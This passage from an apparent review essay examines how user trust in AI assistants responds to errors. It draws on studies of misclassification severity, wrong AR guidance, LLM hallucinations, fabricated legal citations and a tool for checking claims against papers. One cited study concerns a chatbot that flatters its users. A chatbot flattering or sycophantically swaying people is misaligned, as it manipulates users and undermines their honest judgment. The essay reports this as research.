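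Part of this sluggishness may come from the measurement, because random error in S₀ would make people seem to respond less than they do. Many participants also gave inconsistent or out-of-range replies, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 belief changes from 7,200 trials, though looser rules gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49. The figure averages responses to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether people react more strongly to errors than to successes.

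Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. A user who got bad grammar advice would therefore start with somewhat less trust in the assistant's answers about images, even though those were right far more often. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, since bad grammar advice is some evidence about an unfamiliar system.

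Participants relied on the assistant more when they thought it was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. In the analysis that included both factors, the odds of letting the assistant answer were almost seven times as high with complete belief in it as with none. If that relationship is causal, the drop from 0.95 to 0.905 would lower the odds by only about 8 per cent, and most users would carry on as before.

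### When the error comes and how serious it is

People's ratings don't follow the Beta calculation, in which an error has the same effect whether it comes first or last, and an embarrassing error counts as much as a trivial one. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to act as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images with labels supposedly given by an AI. Some people saw no mistakes, while the others saw one harmless image labelled as dangerous, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group had judged beforehand which of these mistakes were severe.

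Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last of 14 images. Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. In the military setting, a single severe mistake on the last image left trust about 0.85 points below the level without any mistake, while a single mild mistake there left it slightly above that level.

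People who saw a mistake at the start had time to change their minds. One participant wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But everyone rated their trust immediately after the last image, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of a late mistake lasts beyond a few minutes.

Freel and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that people forgave severe late mistakes more readily in the social media setting. No differences in that setting were statistically significant, but trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe final mistake than without one. With roughly 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The overall comparison between the two settings was not significant either.

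Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, also found that people judge an error by what it might lead to. Participants rated how well a simulated AI had highlighted people near railway tracks. The people's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not take position into account. A missed person on the tracks should matter more than one on the platform when deciding whether to use a system, but it may be no better evidence of how often the system fails.

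### Following wrong instructions

The experiments above asked people to judge a system. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a University of Vienna thesis, also recorded what people did. In a Graz laboratory, 18 people mixed coloured liquids with help from an AI assistant while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which add text and markers to the wearer's view. In the first of three tasks, the assistant's guidance was wrong for three of the 16 steps. The errors were plausible, but participants had a correct manual in view, and the headset displayed the relevant page beside the assistant's answer.

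Eleven of the 18 followed at least one wrong instruction. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Before the tasks | After the first task | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

Trust fell by 0.81 points among the people who avoided every error and by 0.22 among those who didn't. This is consistent with errors lowering trust only when people notice them. The people the assistant misled did worse on the task but lost less trust in the assistant. With so few participants, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Some participants may also have noticed that an instruction conflicted with the manual and followed it anyway, since Rejc counted those cases too.

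People who reported more trust after the first task had followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), and Rejc treats trust as a predictor of this overreliance. But they rated their trust after the errors, so it is at least as plausible that people who missed the errors had no reason to lower their ratings. The small initial difference between the two groups, only 0.16 points, supports this explanation.

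Trust did not recover, although the assistant's guidance was correct for all 34 steps of the other two tasks. In the Beta calculation, three noticed errors in 16 steps would lower an expectation of 0.95 to 0.89, and 34 correct steps would raise it to 0.94. The participants may have been unable to tell that the later guidance was correct, or may have stopped paying attention to it. In Rejc's earlier study, where the assistant's guidance was highly accurate throughout, average trust stayed at about 3.5.

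### When trust falls and reliance does not

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used such a model, 49 per cent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a slight loss and 31 per cent a significant one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations do not cause blanket mistrust and that users adjust their trust to the situation.

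The first half of that conclusion is fair, but about half of the users did lose some trust. Many of the others may never have noticed a hallucination, since only 68 per cent of users said they had experienced one. If trust was unchanged for all of the other 32 per cent, who hadn't experienced one or weren't sure, then only a quarter of those who knew they had experienced one kept their trust (17 of the 68 per cent). The real share is probably higher, because some people lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

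The evidence that people adjust to the situation comes mainly from their comments. About one in nine described trusting ChatGPT less when the answer mattered more. Much of this is a change in reliance rather than trust. ChatGPT is just as likely to be right about a date when the date is for a university essay, but a mistake there has worse consequences, so checking is more worthwhile. Ryser and colleagues found that some of the 38 per cent who said they always checked its answers also accepted its summaries uncritically.

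Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) measured trust and reliance separately in *PaperTrail*. They asked 26 NASA researchers to improve two drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, participants had a chatbot that linked its answers to passages in the papers. For the other, they had PaperTrail, which divides each answer into separate claims, marks those that the papers don't support and lists claims from the papers that the answer leaves out.

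Trust in the language model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft each participant kept:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version)

Reliance is the share of a draft's words that a participant kept, leaving out common words such as "the". Replacing 50 of 200 words, for example, gives a reliance of 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft and found PaperTrail harder to use. With it, they apparently doubted the text more but didn't have the time or energy to rewrite it.

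However, the measure can't distinguish careless from sensible reliance. Removing an invented finding might change five words, while restyling a sound paragraph might change 50. A participant who corrected every error and left everything else alone would have a high reliance score and would have used the draft very well. Still, the study shows that a loss of trust need not lead to heavier editing.

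Trust can even rise when people find problems. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy on the whole, whether or not they had found any. Many had failed to find the problems they expected. That fits the Beta calculation, in which someone who expects 30 bad answers in 100 and finds 10 should trust the chatbot more. The participants may also have been poor at finding problems, as Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest.

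### Inventions, omissions and misreadings

Research on automation has long compared false alarms with misses. A smoke detector gives a false alarm when it sounds without a fire, and it misses a fire when it stays silent during one. A miss resembles an omission. A false alarm can be a misreading, if the system mistook something that was there, or an invention, if there was nothing to mistake.

Müller's review of earlier experiments finds that false alarms often damaged people's trust and performance more than misses did. Most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks, in which people could easily overlook what the system had missed. In one experiment where both kinds of error were easy to see, they lowered trust by similar amounts. False alarms may therefore lower trust more than misses mainly because people notice them more easily.

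The results of Park and colleagues point the same way. Inventions lowered trust by 1.01 points and omissions by only 0.37, but people also noticed inventions much more often. If an error that nobody notices has no effect on trust, the drop for each noticed error is

drop in trust / (share reporting an error when there is one − share reporting one when there is none).

The effect per noticed error was 1.01 / (0.663 − 0.155), or about 2.0 points, for inventions and 0.37 / (0.394 − 0.155), or about 1.5 points, for omissions. The total effect of inventions was nearly three times as large, but their effect per noticed error was only about 30 per cent larger, and that difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. A noticed omission may therefore lower trust almost as much as a noticed invention.

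False alarms and misses can also affect different parts of a person's behaviour. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) follows earlier research in calling the response to an alarm "compliance" and the response to the absence of an alarm "reliance", which is a narrower use of that word than usual. The two are partly independent. A user who has caught a model inventing forks might check every fork it reports, yet still assume there is no knife on the table if the model doesn't mention one.

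Nobody seems to have compared inventions directly with misreadings. Freel and colleagues used only misreadings, in which the AI labelled something harmless in each image as dangerous. The contradictions in Park and colleagues' experiment were within the reasoning, so that experiment doesn't make the comparison either. An invented object might seem stranger than a wrong colour and so reduce trust more. But people in Zhu and colleagues' experiment caught wrong objects and wrong attributes about equally often, so any difference would have to come from what people conclude after noticing an error. A good experiment would use the same photographs for both kinds of error and match the errors for seriousness and how easily people notice them.

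### Institutions and admissions of uncertainty

Institutions can punish errors that individual users miss. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers had looked for the decisions and could not find them. The judge said lawyers may use reliable AI tools but are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He objected especially to the lawyers standing by the decisions after others questioned them. Courts have since sanctioned many more lawyers for invented citations, so publicity about the problem has evidently not stopped people from relying on citations they haven't checked. Courts can enforce the rule because citations point to public records and the opposing side has a strong reason to look them up, whereas there is seldom an opposing side to check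 an X-ray report for false findings.

Developers could instead try to preserve trust by having models admit uncertainty, but the evidence so far is mixed. Park and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning from hedged to confident and found no significant effect on trust, although people noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident. They assigned the tone at random, so the hedges did not indicate which reasoning was wrong. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), earlier research found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right outputs from wrong ones with the same score. General warnings may help even less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a chatbot that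 flattered them but not how it affected them.

A model that declines to answer when evidence is missing may look worse than one that invents an answer, because users see every refusal but only some of the inventions. Suppose a model declines ten of the 100 reports instead of inventing something in them. If the user starts at Beta(19, 1) and counts each refusal as a failure, their trust falls to about 0.908, compared with 0.975 for the model whose inventions they mostly missed. If they count only the 90 reports the model wrote, their trust rises to 109/110, or about 0.99. The blind user with 100 medicine labels has good reason to leave refusals out of the count, but may not do so without knowing that the other app makes up the labels it cannot see.
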